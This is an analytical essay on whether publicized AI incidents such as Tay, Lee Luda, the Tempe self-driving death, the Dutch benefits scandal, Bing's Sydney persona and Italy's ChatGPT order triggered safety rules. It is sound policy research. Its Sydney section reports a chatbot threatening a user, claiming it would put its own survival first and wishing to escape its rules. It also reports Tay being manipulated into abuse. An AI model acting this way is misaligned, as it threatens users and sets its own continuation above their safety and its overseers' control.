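# Publicized AI incidents as triggers of safety policy and regulation

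## What an AI incident is and how an event can cause a rule

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm to people, property or the environment. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a cloned voice telling voters to stay at home. News outlets have reported such events regularly since the mid-2010s. Over the same period, governments and AI companies have written many safety rules, from statutes to company policies on what to test before a release. It is an open question how much the incidents contributed to these rules, and whether the rules would exist without them.

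Many scholars would expect new regulation to follow dramatic events. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes the history of high-tech regulation as "a path studded with incidents" and thinks it plausible that AI will follow the same path. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, say students of regulation commonly observe that new statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They cite Lawrence Rothenberg's account of this "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs up public opinion and the outcry spurs elected officials to regulate.

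The claim that a disaster led to a new law is very easy to confirm. Widely used technologies have accidents all the time, and legislatures always have bills pending, so almost any new law will come a few months after some disaster. Finding out whether the disaster helped cause the law requires a fixed definition of an incident and tests that could show either that it did or that it didn't.

### Three definitions of an AI incident

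*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the best-known public records of AI incidents, each of which defines an incident differently. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". This definition includes unproven harms and near misses.

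The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, asks for more. Under its definition of 2024, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
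- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD's definition requires that harm has happened, so it excludes near misses. The third record, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss or crisis that does or could do harm, but only if the event "becomes public". If a driverless car brakes just short of a child, the event is therefore an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition but not under the OECD's. It could qualify under AIAAIC's definition only once somebody reports it.

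In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) discuss a real case that AIAAIC lists but that, in their judgment, does not meet the OECD's definition. In 2024, scientific journals published papers with AI-generated introductions, which Agarwal and Nene saw as a matter of the writers' ethics and the journals' screening. They used an earlier, shorter OECD wording, but the newer one would hardly change the result, since nobody was harmed and no protected right was obviously at stake. They also had doubts about the AIAAIC entries on Adobe's training of an image generator on competitors' images and OpenAI's scraping of YouTube to train GPT-4. Either case might qualify under the newer wording, which mentions intellectual property, if the company broke the law.

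Legislators have mostly avoided the general term "AI incident". As Sidhu and colleagues report, the EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which requires actual harm such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), defines a "critical safety incident". This includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

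*AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) makes a more radical proposal, defining an AI incident as an example of AI going wrong that acquires the political force to change the system. Its model case is from September 2020, when a Twitter user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's cropping algorithm kept McConnell's face both times. The post went viral, journalists put screenshots of it in their stories, and Twitter stopped using the algorithm and said it had been wrong to use any algorithm to crop images.

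The Twitter case is good evidence that publicity can change a product without a regulator's involvement. But Shaffer Shane's definition counts an event as an incident only if it changed something, so using it would assume that incidents cause change. AIAAIC's definition has a milder form of this problem because it excludes failures that stay hidden. The AI Incident Database's broad definition works best here because it covers harm or near harm, whether or not it becomes public or leads to change. The database's records are less broad, however. Agarwal and Nene counted 657 incidents in it in May 2024 and found that four named contributors had submitted about half of them, largely from American and British news outlets.

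### Focusing events and policy windows

Most political scientists who study how events lead to laws start from John Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run through government more or less separately, which Schiff (2023) summarizes in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals until they look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable. The political stream consists of the national mood, interest group activity and who holds office.

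A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and the political will to act come together. Kingdon called the people who bring them together policy entrepreneurs. They may have waited years for a problem to attach their proposal to. A disaster supplies only the problem, so the window can close without action if nobody has a workable proposal or the governing party dislikes the one on offer.

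Kingdon's term for the disaster was a "focusing event", and he used it loosely. It took in crises, but also symbols that catch on and the personal experiences of policymakers. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gave it a narrower meaning. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper of which Birkland is a co-author, quote his definition in full. It has five conditions:

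- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The condition about harm covers near misses, which matters for AI, where people argue over whether a limited failure can serve as a "warning shot" of a much worse one. The condition about simultaneous knowledge concerns power, because those who would rather keep an issue among insiders can no longer do so when everyone hears of it at once.

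DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months and it was not confined to one place. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* instead presents the pandemic as "a prime example". The classification matters because harm that builds up case by case reaches officials as what Kingdon called an indicator, a statistic that gets worse, and tends to lead to action more slowly. One of Lupo's own examples of regulation through incidents is such an indicator, the 50,000 road deaths a year in the United States in the 1960s. Their total, rather than any single collision, helped to turn attention from careful driving to cars that protect people in a crash.

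Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw or what it will lead to. School shootings rise to the top of the political agenda in the United States but, as DeLeo and colleagues note, do not often lead to policy change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper marked as work in progress, concludes that such events can help to break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves.

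How an event leads to a rule is less settled. According to Lupo, accidents matter mainly because complex technologies fail in ways their makers did not foresee, and regulators learn from accidents where the weak points are. Birkland once held a similar view but now calls it "at best incomplete". In his later account, a large event becomes a symbol, and participants in the debate give it whatever meaning suits their goals. Advocates present the disaster as a policy failure and say their proposal would have prevented it. Opponents try to delay action until alarm fades and the debate turns to costs.

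Both accounts are probably right about some cases. But if Birkland is right about even a good share of them, we learn little about where a bill came from when its sponsor cites a disaster. A policy agenda can also form without a disaster. Schiff read 63 strategic AI documents of the US federal government from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to social or ethical focusing events.

### Five degrees of dependence and four tests

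"The incident led to the rule" can mean that the rule would never have existed otherwise, that it came a year earlier than it would have, or only that someone mentioned the incident in a speech. The dependence scale distinguishes these meanings.

| Rating | What the event did | Evidence that supports the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Brought about a rule that nobody was on the way to making | No earlier draft; the rule follows quickly; places that did not feel the event lack it |
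| Accelerated | Brought forward a rule that was already on its way | A draft existed, and its progress quickened after the event |
| Shaped | Changed the content of the rule, but not its date | A clause that fits the event and appears in no earlier draft |
| Cited | Gave sponsors an argument, with no effect on date or content | Sponsors name the event, while draft and timetable stay as they were |
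| Independent | Nothing | The rule came before the event, or its drafters had other reasons |

A rule gets the highest rating that the evidence supports for the rule as a whole. A clause with a separate history can have its own rating.

The easiest way to test whether an event caused a rule is to check the timing. An accident in May cannot have caused a law that passed in March. Timing is much less useful for showing that an event did cause a rule. Birkland looks for effects on the agenda in the two years after an event, and a busy legislature will pass many laws in that time that it would have passed anyway.

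The next kind of evidence is the rule's text and what its sponsors said about it. Speeches are weak evidence, for the reason Birkland gives. A clause that matches the mechanism of the accident is stronger evidence, particularly if the clause is so odd or narrow that no one would have thought of it without the accident.

Earlier drafts are usually the best evidence of whether an event caused a rule. If a full bill was in committee before the event, the event did not trigger the bill as a whole. Comparing the versions from before and after the event will show which words are new, though those words may have come from some other source.

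The last test is to compare places the event did not affect, such as other countries, other industries, or parts of the same bill unrelated to the accident. If the same rule appeared there too, the event was not necessary for it. Clean comparisons are scarce because news crosses borders. Birkland mentions the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which revived debates about nuclear power in Europe and the United States as well as in Japan, and from which different countries drew different conclusions. Those differences at least suggest that domestic politics partly shaped the results.

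### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the drug law of 1938

A well-documented case from outside AI shows how the tests work. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company began shipping it as Elixir Sulfanilamide in early September.

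*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) puts the dead at more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives 105 deaths. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety studies of new drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had sold it as a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to recover it.

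All five of Birkland's conditions hold fairly well. The deaths were sudden, unusual and limited to patients who took one product, and doctors, officials and newspaper readers learned of them within days of each other. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act about eight months later, on 25 June 1938. Wax writes that Congress passed it "in reaction to this calamity", which looks right from the timing alone.

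Congress was considering a new drug law years before the elixir was sold, which undermines the story that the elixir caused the 1938 Act. Cavers wrote the legislative history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a few months after the Act passed. He had helped to draft the original bill and admits to being "a biased judge", but the dates are a matter of record. Senator Royal Copeland introduced that bill on 12 June 1933. The Senate passed a successor in May 1935 and the House passed its own version in June 1936, but the bill died in a dispute over which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version on 9 March 1937, six months before the first bottle of elixir left the factory. In Cavers's view, there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed" at any time in those five years, and the fight was over how strong it would be.

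So the deaths did not trigger the Act, but they did change it. Cavers holds the tragedy "directly responsible" for a new provision, which Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman put forward in separate bills after the deaths. It barred from interstate commerce any drug not generally recognised as safe until the government had found that it was not unsafe. Chapman's version went into the main bill with minor changes. Cavers concedes that none of the earlier bills would necessarily have prevented the disaster, though they would have given the FDA better grounds for seizing the drug. The drafters of 1933 had worked within the existing system, in which the agency acted after the event, and Cavers thought a general licensing system was politically unattainable. Taken by itself, the new-drug provision rates as "triggered".

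Comparisons with other cases support the same conclusion. FDA Commissioner Walter Campbell, who used the elixir to argue for a stronger law, reminded the public of other deaths, including those from dinitrophenol, a drug that had reached the market some years earlier and was still killing and blinding people. Those deaths had not led to a law. The reformers also lost a dispute on which the elixir had no bearing. They wanted the FDA to control the advertising of food and drugs, but in March 1938, five months after the elixir deaths, Congress left that power with the Federal Trade Commission, which the reformers considered too weak to deter anyone.

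The evidence that the deaths sped up the bill's passage is thinner than the usual accounts suggest. Ballentine says that Congressional action had stalled by 1937 and that the deaths "hastened final enactment". *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (Food and Drug Law Institute, 2018) says that "a drug crisis pushed the bill into law", but also gives much credit to the women's groups that had campaigned for it. Yet the House did nothing with the bill in its special session in the autumn of 1937, only weeks after the deaths. According to Cavers, the dispute over advertising killed the bill in 1936, Congress settled the dispute in March 1938, and the bill passed three months later. Settling that dispute, rather than the deaths, may therefore explain some of the speed.

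"Accelerated" is still the best rating for the Act as a whole. The bill had been before Congress since 1933 and became law within a year of the deaths, with a section that responded to them, and the deaths very likely helped move the House. But both chambers had already voted for some version of the bill, and the dispute over advertising was heading for a settlement. If Massengill had tested the elixir on animals and never sold it, the United States would probably have had a new food and drug law within a few years, but quite possibly one that still let companies sell untested drugs.

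## Tay and other failures from 2016 to 2022

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was one of the first AI failures to make news around the world. Microsoft built it for entertainment, gave it the persona of a teenage girl, and released it on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a vice president at the company's research division, wrote that Microsoft wanted to see whether a chatbot like its XiaoIce, which already had some 40 million users in China, would appeal to Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and material from professional comedians. After the launch, it was meant to keep learning language from the people who talked to it.

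A few hours after the launch, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Much of the abuse that Tay then tweeted was copied from users, because it had a "repeat after me" function and would repeat almost anything, as The Washington Post reported in *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Switching off that function would not have prevented all of the abuse, because Tay also produced some without being told to repeat it. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

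Tay tweeted more than 95,000 times in its first 16 hours. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, and its staff seem to have written some of Tay's replies. After users taught Tay to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games, the bot began answering questions about Gamergate with near-identical lines about equality. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day of its release.

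Lee apologised on 25 March. He wrote that Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The Washington Post noted that he did not specify what the company had overlooked. Calling it an attack also put much of the blame on the users. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted, blamed the design, arguing that anyone building a bot for Twitter in 2016 should have asked how people could use it to hurt someone. A peer-reviewed paper, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), later attributed the problem to the nature of software that changes itself in response to the public.

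Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back briefly, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. It tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, and Microsoft took it down again.

### What Tay changed at Microsoft

The best evidence that Tay affected Microsoft's policies is a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. A week after Tay's launch, he told a developers' conference that the company was "back to the drawing board", as Redmond Channel Partner (2016) reported, and called for "a principled approach to guide our design". Companies rarely write a major keynote in a week, so Microsoft may well have planned the call for principles before Tay failed.

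Nadella was more specific in an interview with Quartz that September. He said one of his biggest lessons was that AI must withstand a "corpus attack", in which people deliberately feed bad data to a system that learns from them. He also wondered whether Microsoft should test a bot on a different audience first. Shepherd, in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*, quotes him as saying at a book launch that the episode had "really influenced our design principles". Nadella had an obvious reason to present an embarrassment as a lesson, but as chief executive he was also in a position to know whether it had influenced Microsoft's design work.

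Of the changes that followed Tay, the restrictions on its successor, Zo, best fit the failure. Microsoft released Zo some months later and ran it until 2019. Zo shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious topics, and left if a user kept pressing. Given XiaoIce's success, Microsoft would probably have built another English-language chatbot anyway, but the restrictions are hard to explain without Tay.

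The evidence that Tay prompted Microsoft's November 2018 chatbot guidelines is weaker. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* describes them as "no doubt occasioned by" Tay. VentureBeat likewise wrote that ethical bot building had been "top of mind" at Microsoft since Tay, and quoted Lili Cheng, the executive who announced the guidelines, on the lessons of "[our] experiences". The quotation omits the products she named. In the original announcement (Microsoft, 2018), Cheng did not mention Tay and attributed the lessons to Comic Chat, a graphical chat service of the 1990s, and to "more recent work with tools such as Cortana and Zo".

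Still, some of her advice fits Tay closely. She recommended filtering offensive text to protect a bot from abuse, and said that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. Zo had such limits because of Tay, so Tay probably had some indirect influence on the guidelines.

Commentators have also linked Tay to Aether, Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, and to the rules that came out of it. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* calls the failure a "wake-up call" for a company with few internal processes for governing AI, and presents the later policies as safeguards against a repeat. Natasha Crampton, the Microsoft official interviewed for the article, does not mention Tay in her quoted remarks.

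The committee's co-founder tells its history without Tay. In *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set up the committee in 2016. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, which Microsoft would have to review before release. In 2019 the committee helped to form the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for teams that build or sell AI. (ITPro dates Aether to 2017 and the office to 2018.)

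The text of the rules suggests that Tay was not their cause, although the timing would allow it. The rules count a use as sensitive if it is likely to cause significant physical or psychological injury, to affect someone's legal status or access to things like credit and jobs, or to restrict human rights. These criteria fit facial recognition or loan decisions far better than a joking chatbot, though someone could have flagged Tay for discrimination. Other companies took similar steps without a comparable chatbot failure. Google published AI principles in June 2018 after its employees protested against a military contract.

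Microsoft has attributed less influence to Tay than commentators have. Its training course *Prepare for responsible AI* describes Tay as an early lesson that "reinforced the need to anticipate misuse", but does not connect it with any committee or rule. Microsoft still had to restrict Sydney, the persona of its Bing chatbot, after a public launch in 2023.

No law appears to trace back to Tay. The closest is California's 2018 bot disclosure law, but it covers bots that pose as people to sell something or influence a vote, and Microsoft had always presented Tay as a machine. Most offensive speech is legal in the United States, and nobody had suffered a loss that a court could easily measure in money. In the week of the Tay incident, the Future of Life Institute (2016) published a legal commentary on who should be held responsible for what a learning machine does. The commentary described the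 question as "less urgent" for a chatbot than for an educational tool or an autonomous weapon.

### Lee Luda in South Korea

A very similar failure did lead to a penalty five years later, because the company had also broken a privacy law. In December 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted about 750,000 users within weeks. Some drew it into sexual conversations, and others published its disparaging replies about lesbians and disabled people. Users also noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in its answers. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, about three weeks after launch.

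The names appeared because Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot, Lee Luda, on private messages. The company ran apps that analysed people's conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and told them how their partner felt about them. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' privacy policies mentioned the "development of new services", but the commission held that people seeking relationship advice could not have expected this use.

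In April 2021 the commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. The grounds also included collecting data on children under 14 without their guardians' consent and posting real messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The fine did not cover the chatbot's remarks about lesbians and disabled people, because the commission had no power to punish offensive output. If Scatter Lab had trained the same chatbot on messages whose writers had agreed to it, the company would probably have suffered only bad publicity, as Microsoft did.

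The fine applied an existing law. At the end of May, a month after the decision, the commission published a privacy checklist for AI developers. South Korea was already writing such guidance and had adopted national ethical standards for AI in December 2020, before the complaints about Lee Luda began. The commission would probably have published a checklist anyway, but the case probably determined its timing and perhaps its emphasis.

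### The death in Tempe, Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

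The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then waited another second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the car maker's own emergency brake while its system was driving.

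AI was therefore a direct cause of the death, but one of several. The board found that the probable cause was the human safety operator, who was looking at her phone and could probably have stopped in time. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

In direct response to the crash, Uber stopped its tests on public roads, and the governor of Arizona, who had courted the industry, suspended the company's permission to test there within about a week. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had removed the one-second delay, left the car maker's automatic braking switched on and put two people in each car.

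The later federal rule is much harder to attribute to the death. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, the most serious ones within a day of learning of them. The order came more than three years after the death, and Birkland looks for an event's effects within two. The idea also predated the death, since California had required collision reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which had been in use during a series of crashes that NHTSA was looking into. Those crashes were a more recent reason to collect data, and the systems involved were in far more cars.

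The safety board had asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, but the order did not require one. In Congress, the House had passed a bill on self-driving cars in September 2017, six months before the crash, but the Senate let its own version lapse at the end of 2018. Herzberg's death didn't break that deadlock the way the *Exxon Valdez* spill had broken an earlier one, and it may have made some senators warier of a bill that was friendly to the industry.

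### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Far more people suffered in the Netherlands, where for more than a decade the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It demanded that they repay all their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. Families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

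The affair was only partly a case of harm by algorithm, although it is a standard example of one. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model that gave each application a risk score, and officials manually checked the highest-scoring applications. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful, and in December 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

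But the model only selected people for checking, and officials then decided that they were fraudsters. The country's highest administrative court upheld the officials' strict reading of the law until 2019. Some 300 families, one of the best-known groups of victims, lost their benefits after a fraud team investigated a single childminding agency. There would still have been a scandal without the model, though perhaps with fewer victims of foreign origin.

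The scandal wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense either, since the harm built up over years and lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament uncovered it gradually. But it brought down a government, which no other case here came close to doing, and it made algorithms a political subject in the Netherlands. Members of parliament asked for a national register of the algorithms that public bodies use, and the government opened one in December 2022, though public bodies had no legal duty to fill it in at first. Amsterdam had opened its own register in September 2020, before the committee reported. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had also struck down SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because its workings were secret. The idea of a register already existed, and the scandal gave the national government a strong reason to adopt it.

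### Ratings

| Event | What followed | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Zo's limits on topics | Shaped | Fairly high |
| Tay | Microsoft's AI principles and 2018 chatbot guidelines | Shaped | Low; rests on Nadella's remarks and on the fit of the advice |
| Tay | Aether and the Responsible AI Standard | Independent | Moderate |
| Lee Luda | Privacy checklist for AI developers | Accelerated | Moderate |
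| Tempe | Uber's new testing rules and its suspension in Arizona | Triggered | High |
| Tempe | Federal crash-reporting order of 2021 | Independent | Moderate; "cited" is defensible |
| Dutch benefits scandal | National algorithm register | Accelerated | Moderate |

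## Bing's Sydney persona and the ChatGPT block in Italy, 2023

Seven years after Tay, another Microsoft chatbot made news around the world. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a chat feature that ran on a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Microsoft, 2023). Within days, testers posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted, threatened or flirted with them, sometimes under the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it.

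Some replies were merely absurd. When testers told the chatbot it had the date wrong, it accused them of lying, as Fortune (2023) reported. Other replies were menacing. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions and then asked for its opinion of him. Bing found his posts by searching the web, called him a threat to its security, and wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

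In the most famous conversation, on the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours. He published his account two days later, and The Irish Times reprinted it as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023). Roose started with ordinary questions, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind where people hide their darkest desires. He asked what Bing's would be like, and the chatbot replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and alive. When he pressed further, it wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message.

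After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It insisted that he was unhappily married and kept returning to the subject, even after he asked for help buying a garden rake. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot on purpose and that it could not do the things it described, but he still had trouble sleeping afterwards.

Sydney is a borderline incident even under the AI Incident Database's broad definition, because nobody came close to physical harm. Some people still took it as a warning shot, but the writer Gwern Branwen cited the reaction to it as a reason to doubt that warning shots work.

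### Microsoft's explanation and the chat limits

Microsoft published its first explanation late on 15 February, the night before Roose's column appeared, as GeekWire noted. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the company wrote that Bing could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft said this happened because long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

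This is plausible because a language model produces each reply by predicting what text should come next, based on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. One strange reply therefore makes another more likely, and the effect can build up over a long conversation. The explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation well, but it fits von Hagen's case less well because the chatbot seems to have turned hostile within a few exchanges, after reading about him on the web.

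On 17 February, the day after the column, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, users who reached five turns had to start a new topic, and the old conversation had to be cleared so it would not confuse the model. The company said most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the limit was a minor concession for Microsoft.

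Users complained anyway, and the original limit lasted four days. Microsoft then allowed six turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February, then raised the limits to ten turns per conversation and 120 a day on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported limits of 20 and 200 by the end of March. Microsoft also let users choose between a more precise and a more creative tone, which gave them some control over the second cause it had named.

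The bad conversations almost certainly caused the limits. In a post quoted by TipRanks, Microsoft wrote that it had set them "in response to a handful of cases" in which long chats confused the model. It is less clear how much Roose's column contributed. Before it was published, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Roose that the company might experiment with shorter conversations, and other testers' screenshots were already circulating.

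Publicity in general probably mattered, because Microsoft could have seen the behaviour earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that, months before Roose's conversation, an earlier version of the chatbot had told a user in India named Gupta that he was "alone and powerless" and that nobody would believe him. Microsoft still launched the new Bing without a five-turn limit on conversations. The comparison is imperfect, since one complaint from a small test is easy to miss and the company may never have connected it with long conversations.

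No law or regulator's order is known to have resulted from the Sydney episode. Legislators may well have mentioned it in 2023, when AI became a popular subject for hearings, but a mention would count only as "cited" on the dependence scale. Sydney's influence would also be hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 had already surprised the public with what AI could do.

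### Italy's orders on Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already acted against another chatbot when Microsoft launched the new Bing. On 2 February 2023 it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, its companion chatbot. The Garante relied on press reports and on tests of the app, which had given replies unsuitable for children and had no real age check. Minors cannot make a binding contract of this kind under Italian law, so the Garante held that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal ground for processing their data. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

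Italy's order blocking ChatGPT followed a data leak. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

Ten days later the president of the Garante signed an urgent order that stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. He could act alone in an emergency, provided that the authority's four-member board ratified the order within 30 days, which it did on 8 April. The Garante (2023) gave four grounds under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

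- OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it had collected.
- It had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

The leak is not among these four problems, all of which had existed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In the order, the Garante cited only "numerous media reports" about how ChatGPT worked. It also did not mention the suicide of a Belgian man who had confided in a different chatbot, which had been in the newspapers that week. The Garante did mention the leak when it announced the order to the press, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a story by the Italian news agency AGI. OpenAI later told a court in Rome that press reports about the leak had led the Garante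 to intervene.

The leak probably explains why the Garante acted at the end of March, but not what it objected to. The order on Replika, issued almost seven weeks before the leak, suggests that the Garante would eventually have acted against ChatGPT anyway. It similarly restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025, after what the Garante (2026) described as millions of downloads within days. Nor was the leak enough to cause a block by itself, since data protection authorities elsewhere in the EU had the same law and the same news but left ChatGPT available.

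### What OpenAI conceded

The Garante's order restricted the use of data and did not mention blocking the website. OpenAI itself cut off access from Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he thought the company was complying with privacy law, The Decoder (2023) reported. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces the Garante's warning that defying the order could lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

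OpenAI and the Garante held a video meeting on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April to get the restriction suspended. OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data. It also had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, ways to object to this use of their data and to have false information about them corrected or erased. Finally, it had to stop naming its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and rely instead on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", which the GDPR allows if people's rights do not outweigh it.

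To protect children, OpenAI also had to ask Italian users their age before letting them back in, and submit a plan by the end of May for verifying ages. The final demand was that it run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the nine measures dealt with the security failure that had exposed subscribers' details.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that the changes included a page explaining what personal data OpenAI used for training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes another change, a form that let users across Europe keep their conversations out of training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT after discussing the Italian case.

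The notices and the age question for Italian users are much clearer results of the Garante's order than the setting OpenAI released worldwide on 25 April, which let users turn off their chat history and keep new conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of work and not from the Italian ban. She had an interest in saying so, but three and a half weeks is a short time to design and release such a feature from scratch.

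### The €15 million fine and its annulment

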